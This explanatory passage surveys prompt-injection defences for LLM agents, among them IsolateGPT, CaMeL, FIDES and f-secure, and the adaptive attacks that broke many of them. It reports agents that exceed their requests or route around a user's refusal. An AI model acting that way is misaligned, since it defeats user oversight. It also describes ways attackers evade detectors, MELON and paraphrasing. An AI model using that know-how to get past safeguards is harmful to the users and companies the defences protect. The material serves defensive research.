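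In its August 2026 guidance, OWASP treats limits on what a hijacked model can do as the most effective defence against prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues add that operators should expect compromises in normal operation and keep logs detailed enough to detect and reconstruct them.

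### IsolateGPT

In March 2024 a group that included three of the researchers who had surveyed ChatGPT's plugins proposed running each app separately instead of in one shared context window. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *ISOLATEGPT*, describe a system, which they first called SecGPT, with a central hub and a "spoke" for each app. Each spoke runs as a separate process with its own model and memory. If Maria asked this system to email Tom the project plan, it would work as follows:

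1. The hub's planner, a language model, reads Maria's request and the descriptions of the available apps. It chooses the email app and notes that the file app may have to help.
2. The hub starts the email app's spoke and, with Maria's permission, gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. Its spoke asks the hub for that function without learning which app will provide it.
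4. The hub replies with a fixed format for the request and for the answer.
5. The spoke fills in the request. The hub asks Maria for permission and passes the request to the file app, whose answer returns by the same route.
6. The system asks Maria to confirm before the email goes out, because nobody can unsend it.

A program without a language model handles the messages at the hub and at each spoke. It drops any message in the wrong format, and nothing written in a message can change its rules. A program can easily check the format of a date or a number, but not of free text, so the system also relies on the user to screen exchanges. The hub compares each request with the plan it made from the user's own words. If the request does not fit the plan, the permission window contains a warning.

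Researchers ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and against a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached a permission window, which always showed a warning, and would have succeeded only if the user had agreed.

A malicious ride-hailing app told the model to add $10 to a rival app's fares, which worked when both apps shared a context window. In IsolateGPT, the attack failed because the rival's fare came from a separate model that never received the instruction. Isolation also protected private data when no app was malicious. Without it, a travel app that asked for personal information received details of the user's heart surgery, which the user had given to a medical app. IsolateGPT asked for the user's permission before sharing them.

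IsolateGPT completed test tasks with apps as accurately as the shared system, but more slowly. It added less than 30% to the time for 78 of the 103 queries (75.73%), but 42 of the 103 needed no app. When a task needed several apps, the average time roughly doubled, from 30 to 65 seconds in one set of tasks and from 25 to 49 in another. These times exclude how long a user would take to decide on permissions, because the researchers had the software grant every permission automatically. In a sample of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

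### An attack that stays inside the task

IsolateGPT does not protect an app from the text that the app reads. An attacker can use a malicious email to take over the email app's model and misuse the app's permissions. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) demonstrates three attacks that got past IsolateGPT. In one, a user asked the assistant to read emails about company budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. An attacker's email contained an instruction to send all the budgets to an outside address. Because the user's request required reading and sending email, IsolateGPT treated the attacker's instruction as part of the task, and the user approved it.

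To catch this attack, software has to track which text led to an action as well as which app carries it out.

### Labels that follow the data

Computer scientists have studied this kind of tracking since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. Software attaches a label to each piece of data and passes the label on to everything computed from it. In Maria's assistant, a label could record whether a text is trusted and who may read it:

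| Text | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Project plan | Trusted | Maria and Tom |
| Printing firm's email | Untrusted | Maria and the printing firm |
| Answer based on all three | Untrusted | Maria |

A model's answer is only as trustworthy as its least trusted source, and only people permitted to read every source may read it. If R₁ and R₂ are the sets of people permitted to read two texts, only those in R₁ ∩ R₂ may read a text that combines them.

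Before each action, a program compares the labels with a set of rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic ones:

- **Trust:** the assistant may take an action with consequences only if the decision to act and all its details come from trusted text.
- **Secrecy:** the assistant may send a text only to people who are permitted to read it.

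The secrecy rule would prevent an injected email from making the assistant send the project plan to the printing firm. Maria asked the assistant to tell Tom about the delivery date, but a strict version of the rule would prevent that too, because the printing firm did not write to Tom. A developer could require only that the decision to send the message and the choice of recipient come from trusted text, and treat the sharing as Maria's own decision.

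Labels are hard to follow through a language model. Software can trace a number through a calculation, but nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context window influenced a model's answer. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) still describes this as a challenge. The safe assumption is that the whole context window influenced the answer. With that assumption, once Maria's assistant has read one email from outside, all its later decisions count as untrusted, and the trust rule blocks them. Three designs from 2024 and 2025 avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

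### f-secure

f-secure, which Wu and colleagues presented together with their attacks on IsolateGPT, divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner is a language model that reads only trusted text. It writes one step at a time in a fixed format, naming the tool and its inputs. The executor, an ordinary program, carries out the step. A security monitor stores the result, shows the planner any trusted parts and gives it a reference to the rest. If a step requires an untrusted document to be summarised, a separate model does it.

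In the budget example, the user had marked colleagues as trusted. The planner therefore received two budgets, of $724 and $1,024, but not the attacker's email, and could decide to notify the manager.

The guarantee is called "execution trace non-compromise". Let q be the user's request and π a sequence of steps. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information with the same trusted text but possibly different untrusted text. Then

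Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂]

An attacker who changes the untrusted text cannot make any sequence of steps more or less likely, but can still affect the content of the results. For instance, a web page could contain an instruction not to summarise it, and the model that writes the summary might follow that instruction.

Costa and colleagues argue that f-secure as built falls short of this guarantee, because untrusted data can influence the plan indirectly. This could happen because the planner writes a new step whenever one fails, and an attacker's text might determine whether a step fails.

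f-secure reduced the success rate of a public set of injection attacks to 0% with all four models tested, compared with 28.7% for an ordinary agent running GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers labelled every tool's output as untrusted, so no attack reached the planner, and the result mainly confirms that the software worked as designed.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks usually stayed the same or improved, though on one set of tasks it fell from 80% to 60% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two of the three sets consisted of typing out words, in one case with a separate tool for each letter. These two sets hardly test whether an assistant can still complete a task when its next step depends on text from an untrusted source.

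### CaMeL

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, the planner writes a whole program before any untrusted text arrives. The design builds on Willison's "Dual LLM" proposal from 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. For Maria's request, a simplified program might look like this:

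```
mail = search_mail("brochures")
plan = search_files("project plan")
answer = quarantined_model("Does the delivery date fit the plan?", mail, plan)
send_message("Tom", answer)
```

If the printing firm's email contains an instruction to forward the plan to an outsider, the privileged model never reads it. The quarantined model might follow it, but can only return text. The program will still send one message, to Tom, though the message may be false or misleading.

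*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new one. CaMeL also records where each value came from and checks it against the developer's policies before every tool call. Those policies matter when, for example, the program takes a recipient's address from a document that an attacker could have edited.

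*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains why a sandbox alone cannot replace CaMeL. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can send private data out in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL's policies can take into account where the data came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as error handling make it hard to check a program's information flows in advance.

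The guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. Someone had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent fetched the data, and the second summarised it and included the summary in a request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

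The researchers' repair, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and untrusted data. They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo, a public test of agents in simulated workplaces. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The repair hardly changes the average, but an attacker who knew about the gap it closes would target that gap.

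### FIDES

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing earlier results, as ordinary agents do. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the text.

Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. If Maria asks the assistant to check her last three emails and enter any meeting in her calendar, the main model has to determine whether there is a meeting. FIDES can send this question to a quarantined model that may answer only yes or no. The main model reads the answer, which is too short to contain an instruction. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable that goes straight to the calendar. An attacker could still cause a false calendar entry, but could not make the assistant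 do something else.

FIDES formally guarantees "explicit secrecy" for private data, which means that running the same sequence of actions on two sets of data that differ only in their secrets must produce the same public data. The guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from the choice of actions. If the assistant writes to a supplier only when a secret budget exceeds $10,000, the supplier can learn something about the budget just from receiving a message. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block almost every outward action after the assistant had read anything secret.

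In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the rules were off and none when they were on. However, the labels were unusually favourable because the researchers marked as untrusted every kind of field that the test's attacks used. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attackers will write.

### What strict separation costs

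Rules this strict can also stop an assistant from doing useful work. Costa and colleagues measured how many ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

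Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. That is a large loss, although an agent under the same rules without FIDES's variables completed only 42%. The paper's much smaller figure, a 6.3% loss, is for OpenAI's stronger o1 model with the rules switched off. With the rules on, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks using o1, compared with 41% using GPT-4o.

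Some of the loss is intentional. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment, because otherwise anyone who could edit the file could control where the money goes. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

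Maria's instruction to do whatever Tom asks in his email is a request of this kind. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeed much more often when the user leaves the choice of action to the text. The tasks that strict separation rules out are therefore among the most dangerous. That is a good reason to accept some of the loss, but it will not satisfy a user who bought an assistant to handle such tasks. Ma and colleagues also point out that people typically leave at least some details for the agent to fill in.

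Estimates differ on how much CaMeL interferes with ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in performance as comparatively modest in earlier tests, and found that with multi-CaMeL it tended to shrink as models became more capable. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much worse result from a rerun on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, completed 59 and let four attacks through. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and were promoting a competitor, so the result may understate what CaMeL can do.

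Coding agents are especially hard to fit into these designs. They write free-form shell commands, and one command can read a file, change it and contact a server. *INFUSE* (2026) added a control modelled on CaMeL to such an agent, and the attack success rate hardly changed. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation.

These methods can also be slow, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). The extra calls to a quarantined model are a more likely cause of delay than the label checks, which in f-secure took about a ten-thousandth of the time the model needed to write a step.

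The survey also calls for principled ways to relax labels when it is safe. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company could mark a document as trusted if it passes an injection classifier. The system could then complete more tasks, but its security guarantee would be only as reliable as the classifier.

### Least privilege

A company can also limit the damage without tracking labels by following the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs. OWASP applies this to agents by recommending fewer tools, fewer functions in each tool and narrower permissions. It ranks excessive agency, the risk these measures address, third on its 2026 list, up from sixth.

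Maria's assistant needs to read mail but not delete it, and to search project folders but not personnel files. If it can send messages only to colleagues and cannot load outside links or images, it lacks the ability to communicate externally, which is one of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

Permissions that an administrator sets in advance have to cover every task, so they are too broad for most of them. Progent, a system from 2025, blocks any tool call that its policy does not allow. In SecureClaw's comparison, 24 of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent, and it completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. But with INFUSE's coding agent, where the policy was a list of permitted operations derived from the user's task, the score for useful work fell by 64 to 75% on three of the four models with utility results.

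Least privilege cannot stop an attack that uses only the tools the task requires. The budget theft was such an attack, because the assistant needed to read and send email. When Costa and colleagues tested Tool Filter, a defence in which the model discards the tools it will not need before it starts work, twenty injections still succeeded.

### Why users approve too much

Many systems leave the remaining decisions to the user. IsolateGPT's protection, for example, depends on users refusing when warned. Wu and colleagues assumed that users would refuse and did not test this on real people.

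Evidence from coding agents suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users switch on this "YOLO mode" because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of approval prompts in a session.

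In 31 reports, the confirmation prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. Reports like these are unlikely to include cases where a user stopped a bad command, so they do not show how often confirmation works.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found similar habits among software practitioners, who clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A product that learned from their past approvals could therefore treat those given out of fatigue as signs of trust. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Refusing a request may not stop an agent, because agents look for another way to reach the goal.

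Fewer, more informative permission prompts would probably help. IsolateGPT lets users grant a permission once, for a session or permanently, but it does not allow permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending an email or buying something. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. A system with labels could ask only when an action breaks a rule, so Maria would be asked about an unexpected recipient but not about every message to Tom.

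### What products use in 2026

Coding tools have adopted some of these ideas. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex distinguish between approving one action and granting permission for a session or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. Anthropic introduced an Auto Mode in Claude Code partly to reduce approval fatigue. Permission systems can restrict where an agent may act, and they increasingly consider the user's instructions when deciding whether to allow an action. If a language model makes that decision, the check is again probabilistic, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

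Chatbots and office assistants also use fixed limits. Copilot restricts links and images, for example, and Gemini's Python environment is isolated. These limits are easier than labels to add to an existing product because nobody has to decide how far to trust each document.

Developers who want stronger guarantees can start from the public code for IsolateGPT or f-secure. IsolateGPT also has an add-on for LlamaIndex, a popular framework for LLM applications, and Microsoft has published a tutorial for FIDES. A company that adopts information-flow control still has to label its own data, write its own policies and choose carefully how to connect its agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* found that the loss of useful work depends strongly on those connections, though its analysis did not run any language models.

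## How the defences fared when attackers adapted

Many of the low attack success rates that developers report for their defences come from tests against fixed lists of attacks. These tests are easy to run and others can repeat them, but they overstate safety. Developers can see the list, so they may tune the defence to it, even unintentionally. A real attacker can also study the defence, drop the attacks it blocks and write new ones.

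A real attacker can also try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts.

However, attempts are often not independent. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that repeating attacks on agents raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers. CAISI describes this work in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Two independent attempts at 57% would have given 82%, so some attacks must have worked almost every time while others kept failing. The formula for independent attempts applies to one target with a known chance of failure, and an average over many targets can mislead in either direction.

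### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the test that most later studies of agents use. It simulates four workplaces with working tools and invented data. The researchers paired every ordinary task in a workplace with every attacker's goal there, which gives 629 security tests:

| Workplace | Ordinary tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
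| Office (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to an outsider |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible |

The attack text appears where an outsider could have put it, such as in an email or on a web page. After each run, a short program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the attack worked, for example by moving money or sending a message. The program does not use a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

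AgentDojo reports utility and security separately. It gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, the share it completes correctly during an attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate.

The strongest built-in attack is a message that claims to be important and asks the agent to do the attacker's task first. It succeeded in 47.7% of cases against GPT-4o when it addressed the model and the user by name. Using the wrong names cut the rate to about 23%. Choosing the best of four wordings for each case raised the rate by about ten points, so even this small adaptation helped the attacker.

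Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many developers have still reported results only for the built-in ones. A filter or model that has learned to distrust messages marked as important can stop nearly all of these, but an attacker can get past it by presenting the same instruction as routine office procedure.

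### People against jailbreak defences

In the 2024 paper *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, compared experienced human attackers with six automated attacks. They tested four defences for Llama-3-8B-Instruct: circuit breakers; latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to withstand disturbances of its internal state; DeRTa, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun to answer; and Cygnet, a closed product from the security company Gray Swan.

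The attackers had 240 harmful requests. Each attacker had 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one. They could hold a long conversation with the model but could not see its internals or token probabilities.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
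| Cygnet | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 70.4% |

Successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence, and about 92% needed more than one turn. The published dataset contains 537 of the jailbreaks, comprising 2,912 prompts.

The researchers advise against using the table to compare human and automated attacks directly, because the automated attacks had a single turn each and human testing costs far more. But the table does show that automated attacks can produce a wrong ranking of defences, since Cygnet looked safer than circuit breakers under automated attacks but not under human ones.

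### Eight defences for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence and white-box access to the agent. Three of the defences detect injections, using a trained classifier, a language model that answers yes or no, or a filter for improbable text. Four change the input by adding a warning, putting delimiters around tool output, paraphrasing that output, or repeating the user's request after it. The last retrains the model on injections it has resisted.

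The attacker uses GCG to find a string of tokens to add to the injected instruction. If there is a detector, the search has to satisfy two aims at once:

L = α·L_attack + (1 − α)·L_detect

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. The trained classifier had caught 61% of the original attacks, but it caught 1% of the new ones against one agent and 10% against the other.

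The filter for improbable text would catch the gibberish that GCG produces, so the team switched to a search that produces more readable strings. To get past the paraphrasing defence, they added a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first one intact.

Every defence failed in more than half of the cases. Only 9% of ordinary attacks had succeeded against the undefended agent based on Llama-3-8B, but this natural resistance also gave little protection against the adapted attacks. The test covered only 100 cases and two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers computed a new attack string for each case. They did not measure utility.

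### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences, including several whose developers had already tested them with optimised attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

The attacks used four search methods. In each, the attacker proposes a text, scores the result, and uses what works best to write the next proposal.

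- The gradient method is GCG. The researchers consider it unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model writes a text, sees the defended system's answer and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. After a batch of such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights towards whatever scored well.
- The evolutionary search keeps a pool of attack texts. One language model rewrites the promising ones, and another rates the results from 1 to 10. The search may query the defended system up to 800 times per case.
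- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt.

Six of the twelve defences date from 2024: spotlighting, StruQ, circuit breakers, Protect AI's injection detector, "sandwiching" (repeating the user's request after the untrusted text) and RPO (adding an optimised passage to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks). The other six are from 2025, including Meta's larger successor to SecAlign and a second version of Prompt Guard.

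Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. These are some of the earlier results beside the new ones:

| Defence | Earlier attack success rate | New rate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (2024) | 3.1% with datamarking | 99% | Evolutionary search |
| StruQ (2024) | At most 2% for handwritten attacks, 58% for GCG | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit breakers (2024) | 3.8% and 9.8%, averaged over attacks on two models | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
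| Protect AI's detector (2024) | About 8% in AgentDojo's first tests | 90% | Evolutionary search |
| Meta's successor to SecAlign (2025) | 2% | 96% | Evolutionary search |

RPO failed in 98% of cases against attacks that used reinforcement learning and in 96% against GCG. The old and new rates in the table often come from different models and tasks, so the gaps between them are only approximate.

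Nasr and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both the built-in attack and the evolutionary search against each defence on the same 80 pairs of tasks and goals from AgentDojo. They measured utility on all of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: built-in attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | GPT-5 Mini: search | GPT-5 Mini: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
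| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% | 76% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% | 66% |

The built-in attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a developer who tested on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a defence that did nothing.

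PIGuard resisted the search best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching make a model no more robust. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. That difference is too large to come from the choice of 80 cases, though some of it could still be chance, because the search's results vary a lot from run to run and the team ran it once per case.

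The defences also did little to slow the attacker. On Gemini, successful searches needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 14 with spotlighting. The highest median was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini.

Attackers can defeat MELON more often if they know how it works. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the untrusted text, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is not summarising. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

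Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office notices. They described the attacker's action as a step the assistant had to complete before answering, such as logging the request by email. A filter that blocked all such notices would also block many real ones.

People did better than the search. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one participant succeeded on every combination. The comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each combination. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most submissions failed, and fewer than 1% worked against spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, but people made so many that some still succeeded.

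### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models. In the main test, a user's conversation with Gemini includes private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation that contains an injection. The attack succeeds if Gemini calls a function that sends the private information to the attacker.

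The attacker cannot see the conversation in advance, so the same text has to work in many conversations. The team developed each text on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on others. An attacker could produce a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 Flash for less than $10.

Researchers tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, including spotlighting, against three automated attacks. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an attack adapted to the defence did at least as well as one developed against the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defended model's responses gave poor feedback to the attack's automated search. The researchers therefore recommend testing defences with both kinds of attack.

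For Gemini 2.5, Google added successful attacks to the training data, paired with the answers the model should have given. It then replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself did much better:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
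|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Attacks | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (one model writes, another suggests improvements) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (adds random tokens that help) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google reports that attack success rates fell by an average of about 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the best method, and that method's success rate through the calendar tool fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain why the best attack's success rate fell more on email.

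Google got a much better result by warning the model, after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. With the warning, Tree of Attacks succeeded in the calendar test 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. A warning like this would get in the way of a user who wanted the assistant to send private information to someone, such as a passport number to a travel agent.

### Rates for newer models

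In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured how much more often attacks succeed when the attacker can learn from failed attempts. A language model attacked an agent for up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the agent's earlier answers, but the agent had no memory of previous rounds and so could not detect repeated attempts. Across 21 scenarios, the success rate rose from 0–1% after the first round to between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds, depending on the model under attack.

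Repetition could account for much of this growth, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time. A successful attack does the same damage to a company running an agent whether the attacker learned from earlier answers or just kept trying. Measuring the effect of learning would require comparing these attackers with others that make 15 attempts without seeing the answers.

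On average, attacks succeeded about as often against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) as against GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Combining three attacking models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

Attackers' success against Anthropic's Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the task, according to the company's own figures, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Ten independent attempts at 17.8% would have given an 86% chance, so some of the test cases must have been very hard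 to break.

Later models have become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, reports the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a prompt injection test run by Gray Swan. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

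Results for other developers' models vary widely. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used AgentDojo to test these attacks. According to the security company Promptfoo's summary, the best versions of Tree of Attacks succeeded about 4.5 to 4.7% of the time against GPT-5, while one version reached 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Repeated attempts compromised more of the GPT-5 cases. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American ones.

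### What real attackers can do

Developers of defences can fairly reply that researchers give themselves advantages that few criminals have. An outsider who emails Maria cannot inspect her assistant's model or watch its tool calls. Sending her 800 versions of an email would probably attract attention. A provider can also limit an account's requests or close the account.

Nasr and colleagues ignored how much effort an attack takes, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in the way encryption is. That standard is sensible for a defence that claims to solve the problem, but the effort an attack takes still matters to a company deciding whether a filter is worth buying.

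The reply is strongest against the white-box results. Zhan and colleagues' attacks and the attention-based attack on SecAlign required the model's weights, so they are weaker evidence about a closed commercial assistant. Nasr and colleagues' attack on StruQ is an intermediate case, because its score used the probabilities of the model's output tokens.

The reply weakens Scale AI's results much less, because Scale AI's attackers had only a chat window and half an hour per request, and someone who wants a jailbreak may spend far longer on a single question. However, the test did not include account closures, which might stop some people before they succeed.

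Google's results also remain relevant, at least for widely sold products, because an attacker can buy the same assistant, test versions of the attack on a private account and send Maria only the one that worked. This is close to what Google tested, and Tree of Attacks does not need access to the model's internals. The attacker's tests would be less reliable if Maria's employer had added its own instructions and filters. Google also tested the model without the safeguards used in its products, so the rates it measured do not apply directly to those products.

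The evolutionary search needed few queries, but the attacker could see the agent's output and, when the defence was a detector, its confidence score. An attacker with a copy of the system to practise on would see the output but perhaps not the score.

Attackers also need less expertise than before. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants such as Claude Code could read a defence's code, find its hidden prompts and write attacks tailored to it. This raised attack success rates by up to 50–60% against three recent defences, including MELON.

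### The designs that the tests skipped

Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or Tool Filter. Both choose the agent's tools or steps before it reads any untrusted text, so in most of the selected cases the attack would certainly have failed. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the twelve failures are therefore evidence about prompts, training and filters, not about system-level designs.

A useful test of such a design would concentrate on tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what it reads, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. AgentDojo contains some suitable cases. In 17% of its security tests, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. Tool Filter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's built-in attack on GPT-4o to 7.5%, but an attacker who knew about the filter would target those cases.

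AgentDojo gives each agent one task and then resets it, so it doesn't test injected instructions that take effect only when a later request makes the right tool available. This could happen in an assistant that someone uses all day. Debenedetti and colleagues noted this limitation in 2024.

They also noted that isolation does not stop an attacker who only wants to change an answer, such as a hotel owner who uses a listing to tell the model to recommend the hotel. A test that looked only for forbidden actions would count this as a successful defence.
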